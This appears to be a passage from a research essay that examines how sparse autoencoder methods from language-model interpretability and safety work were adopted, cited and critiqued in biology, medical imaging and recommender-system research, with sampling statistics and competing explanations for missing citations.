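| Biology | 6 | 5 | 36–99.6% | Cunningham, Gao (3 each) | 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Medical imaging | 11 | 11, by selection | – | Cunningham (10) | – | 0 of 3 checked |
| Recommenders | 6 | 6 | 54–100% | Bricken, Gao (5 each) | 0 | 0 of 6 |

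Of the 39 papers, 31 cite Cunningham and colleagues, 25 cite Gao and colleagues, and 23 cite *Towards Monosemanticity*. Fifteen cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, 12 cite *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and 4 cite Conjecture's interim report. This order would probably hold in a larger sample, since the same two or three works are the most cited in every field.

Recommender papers cite an average of 3.5 origin works each, slightly more than the 3.1 in the language sample, so citations of the origin works don't consistently decline with distance from language research. Biology has the lowest average, 1.8, and it falls to 1 without Kendiukhov's paper, which cites all six origin works.

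### How little eight papers can show

If a share $p$ of a field's papers cite an origin work, the chance that eight papers drawn at random all do so is $p^8$. The lower end of the 95 percent interval is the share at which that chance is only 2.5 percent:

$$p^8 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/8} \approx 0.63$$

So more than a third of the field's papers could ignore the safety research, and a sample of eight might still, by chance, include none of them. The calculation also assumes that the eight papers are independent, but three of the language papers study nearly the same question. Counting those three as one reduces the lower limit to 54 percent. The interval also doesn't account for the fact that none of the samples was random.

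The gap between biology and language research is due to one paper, by Kalra and colleagues. If papers in the two fields were equally likely to cite the safety work and one of the 14 did not, the chance of it being one of the six biology papers would be 43 percent. The samples therefore give no reason to think the fields differ in how often their papers cite an origin work.

Pooling the three samples that weren't selected by citation gives 19 of 20 papers, with an interval of 75 to 99.9 percent. This interval is narrower than any single sample's, but the pooled result doesn't describe a real field, because it combines eight papers from language research, six from biology and six on recommender systems.

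The result on motives is also uncertain. None of the 21 papers had a safety motive, but the true share could still be as high as 16 percent. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, 12 percent of SAE studies on language models had safety as their main topic. If the adopting fields had the same share, a sample of 19 papers would contain none about 9 percent of the time. The real difference between language-model studies and the adopting fields is probably larger, because a paper can have a safety motive without having safety as its main topic. But the check covered the motives of only two language papers, far too few for a comparison.

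### Citing the work without sharing its purpose

The most-cited paper in the pooled sample, by Cunningham and colleagues, mentions in its introduction the risk that AIs might deceive people. Adopters who read the introduction used the method without taking up this safety argument, which is a normal way to use a methods paper.

Nakka wants doctors to be able to understand a model's decisions before they adopt it. Wang and colleagues expect transparency to make recommendations fairer and more trustworthy, and *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* adds user control to these benefits. Alfasi and colleagues mention auditing. Like the safety researchers, these researchers want to know what a model relies on before they trust it. But they worry about a missed tumour or an unfair recommendation, and don't mention models that deliberately deceive their developers.

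A citation count can't distinguish these purposes, as Kendiukhov's single-cell paper showed. The glaucoma paper by Walton and colleagues and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* cite only the paper by Gao and colleagues, which is a doubtful "safety paper" because its main text gives no safety reason.

### What comes back to language-model research

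If research in the adopting fields has produced new knowledge about SAEs, papers on language models and on theory should sometimes cite it. Three recent works differ widely in how they use biology and medicine.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in an ICML position paper that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. When introducing the method, they say that SAEs also work on "vision or biological models", but they cite only biological examples: InterPLM, Evo 2 and the protein paper by Adams and colleagues. They use these references only to show how widely the method applies. The two successes they examine in detail both involve text.

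Yet biology offers a good test of the argument. Kalra and colleagues used SAE features to filter false reports of DNA changes, a task defined in advance, and a much simpler method did better. The same SAE also turned up a feature for deletions of Alu elements, which nobody was looking for. Peng and colleagues describe the same contrast but didn't look for it in biology.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) use medicine as a source of text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained SAEs on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 as it processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20 percent more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose ones, and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They argue that an SAE has room for a limited number of features, and that broad training data fills it with common, generic ones.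 The paper's introduction and methods cite much critical work on language-model SAEs but no SAE work on proteins, genomes or scans, although medical researchers had been training SAEs on narrow collections of images since 2024.

Only the third work uses results from other fields as evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of superposition and the methods for recovering features. A central difficulty in language research is the lack of a list of the model's true features to check an SAE against, whereas biology and physics have laboratory measurements and established theories. The review cites Kendiukhov's finding that only 3 of 48 transcription factors produced the expected response, and concludes that matching a feature to a database entry is weaker evidence than it seems. It also cites a study of a fluid simulation model in which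 the SAE's features didn't correspond to the standard ways of breaking down a flow.

In image generation, SAeUron, a method for making a diffusion model unlearn a concept, left visible flaws in 57 percent of images in one test. Using its features only to find the concept, and then replacing the affected patches, reduced the rate to 16.3 percent. The features had located the concept well enough, but turning them up or down damaged the picture. People who steer language models with SAE features could run into the same problem.

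A review can also repeat a weak figure from an adopting field. Shi and colleagues repeat Kendiukhov's figure that 99.8 percent of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition. They attribute the interpretation to Kendiukhov but don't mention how few directions the comparison used. Their table of work outside language models has no row for protein models, tissue images or recommenders, so even this review covers only part of what the adopting fields have found.

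Some citations run directly between fields outside language research. *EXPOSE*, the pathology paper, cites Gujral and colleagues' work on proteins. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite SAE papers on voices, tissue, blood cells and X-rays, mainly to contrast them with their own work on customer vectors. In those other papers, a person can look at or listen to the input to see what a feature responds to, whereas a customer's vector comes from a list of purchases.

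### Too familiar to cite

One explanation for missing citations is that the method has become common knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton named this "obliteration by incorporation" in the 1960s (one paper used here gives the year as 1968, another as 1965) and considered it the highest form of acknowledgement. Few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper, and nobody thinks they are hiding their source. On this view, a biologist who uses an SAE without citing Anthropic is still recognizing the method's importance.

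Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, used software to search the full text of physics papers for phrases that clearly refer to one discovery. They then counted the papers that used such a phrase without citing the work that introduced the discovery. Across 343 topics, these hidden citations were about as common as real ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every real one.

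Papers that draw on a founding work without citing it often cite something else that cites it, which is similar to an intermediary citation. In most of the topics that Meng and colleagues traced, this was true of around 60 percent of hidden citations. The paper by Kalra and colleagues loosely fits the pattern, but its path to the founding work is longer, running through Goodfire's page on Evo 2 and then Goodfire's earlier publications.

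The idea of hidden citations is hard to apply to SAEs for two reasons. First, SAEs are recent. In physics, the probability that a paper mentioning a discovery also cites its source fell by about 20 percent over 20 years, but the oldest origin work for SAEs is only four years old. Second, a discovery collects hidden citations only if its name identifies one source, as "quantum discord" does for specialists. "Sparse autoencoder" doesn't, because the microRNA paper from 2024 uses the same words for an older technique. "Monosemanticity" comes closer. Alfasi and colleagues use it in their title without citing *Towards Monosemanticity*, but they cite its sequel, so the credit isn't really hidden.

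Still, age may matter less than it seems. Hidden citations in physics depended mostly on how much people discussed a topic, and discoveries from 2016 and 2017 already had them. Among recommender researchers, Recombee's circle may be starting to cite the origin works less. Its 2025 paper on compression and its paper on steering each cited four of them, while the later paper by Vančura and colleagues cited only Gao and colleagues. But that last paper trains a recommender without an SAE, so there was less reason to cite the others.

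### Do the warnings travel?

More worryingly, people who don't read the source literature may miss its warnings. The best-known warning is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines whether SAEs help to detect a given concept in a language model's activations, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

The test simulates a practitioner who tries five standard classification methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues then added classifiers built on SAE features to the options and measured whether accuracy on fresh data improved. Over 113 tasks with plenty of training examples, the SAE was chosen 14 times and the average result got slightly worse. The SAE features also didn't help when examples were few or one class was rare, where readable features might have been an advantage.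 They didn't help when some labels were wrong either, which the team tested by comparing one SAE classifier directly with ordinary logistic regression.

According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had helped develop the method, responded to this result and similar research by giving SAEs a lower priority. Meanwhile, adoption was speeding up elsewhere, and 10 of the 18 medical imaging papers date from 2026. A pathologist who learned about SAEs from a 2024 paper could easily have started using them just as some specialists were losing interest.

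Other warnings concern mistakes that are hard to see, such as feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for tumours and another for a particular type of tumour, and their directions are at right angles. An image of that type of tumour activates both features at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. Training can lower the penalty by tilting the second direction until it covers both concepts. The second feature can then reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

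The reconstruction is still perfect, but the general tumour feature no longer activates on that type of tumour. A doctor who looks at the images that activate the feature most will see only tumours and may conclude that it detects all of them. In Gemma 2, researchers found a feature for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word activates instead.

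Only two adopters' complete reference lists were checked for the Kantamneni paper. Both are from recommender research, and neither includes it. But both teams knew about other criticism and acted on it. Alfasi and colleagues cite the work on absorption and chose a Matryoshka SAE to reduce absorption. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite four critical papers, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that SAEs whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones. Kozaczuk's team trained such an SAE on their artificial customers, where the right answer was known, and the fully trained one did better.

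Two reference lists can't show how often criticism spreads from one field to another, but they do suggest that a team can miss the most famous warning and still take several others seriously. Both of the warnings that changed these papers included a practical suggestion, a different design in one case and an extra experiment in the other.

Researchers can also follow the main advice in Kantamneni's paper, to compare SAEs with simple alternatives, without citing it, since many adopters come from fields where such comparisons are routine. Kalra and colleagues cite no origin work, yet they compared their SAE with a random forest and reported that the SAE did worse. Klenitskiy and colleagues tested theirs against a plain classifier for film genres, with a similar result. Ahmadov and Mansoury cite two origin works but did not compare PopSteer with the obvious alternative, shifting the user vectors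 directly.

A poor result on known concepts also doesn't settle whether a biologist should use an SAE. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on the originals has an advantage from the start. But that classifier can't suggest a concept that nobody has thought of. This is a reasonable argument for using SAEs to explore, though a poor defence of the papers that use them to classify.

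### Whose method was it?

The third explanation is that the safety researchers may not have been owed the credit. Sparse coding is decades old, and Peng and colleagues credit the L1 penalty to a 2011 paper by Coates and Ng and the top-k rule to Makhzani and Frey. Language researchers also have a claim to credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers on sparse representations from 2018 to 2023. In one of the earliest, Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors from another model to make each dimension readable. *Towards Monosemanticity* did the same five years later, at a different scale and with a different kind of model.

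The safety community is also in an awkward position to complain about being overlooked. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained publicly that an important paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of relevant research. If safety researchers could overlook earlier work without bad intentions, so can radiologists. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that "mechanistic" often describes a paper's authors and their circle more than its methods, and the label "safety research" can work the same way.

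This earlier work weakens the claim that safety researchers originated the idea, but it does less to weaken the claim that they are the reason other fields use SAEs today. Adopters rarely present their work as a continuation of Subramanian's or of Coates and Ng's. They usually write that SAEs have recently worked well on language models, and they borrow recent techniques. Wang and colleagues, for example, take the top-k rule and a training loss that reduces dead features from Gao's paper. The vision team of Costa and Fel is the clearest exception, since Fel had treated the search for concepts as dictionary learning before the first SAE papers on language models appeared.

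For most of the sampled papers, the third explanation accounts better for additional citations of older work than for missing citations of newer work. Citing older work doesn't leave less room to cite newer work, except where a venue limits the length of the reference list.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The three explanations predict different things. If SAEs are becoming common knowledge, the same authors should cite the origin works in their first SAE paper and stop citing them in later papers that still use the method. This should happen soonest in the fields that discuss SAEs most. Following research groups over several years would show whether it does, and Recombee's papers are the kind of series to examine.

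If adopters are missing warnings, papers that cite no critical work should make more avoidable mistakes. Reviewers who can't see the reference lists could score each paper on whether it compares the SAE with a simple baseline, runs a control with random weights, and tests features by changing them. The comparison would have to be within a field, because biologists and recommender researchers have different habits. It should also look at how papers describe what they cite, because citing a paper doesn't guarantee understanding it. Deng and colleagues, for example, cite *Toy Models of Superposition* and still confuse superposition with polysemanticity.

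If the method reached a field by an older route, that field's papers should use older designs and code as well as older references. Software is useful evidence because researchers seldom choose it out of courtesy, as they sometimes do with citations. Klenitskiy and colleagues trace sparse coding back to studies of the visual cortex, so their references alone would support either origin. But they trained their SAEs with the public library *dictionary_learning* and changed the activations with another, *NNsight*. Both are tools from interpretability research, which shows that they took the method from that field.

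Someone first has to decide which citations are missing. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) notes that fields can have different and equally justifiable customs, so there may be no single correct reference list. It describes experiments in which several experts independently choose references for the same text. A similar experiment could ask biologists and interpretability researchers which paper to cite for the SAE in a protein paper's methods section. If the biologists agree on InterPLM and the interpretability researchers on *Towards Monosemanticity*, much of what looks like missing credit is a difference in custom.
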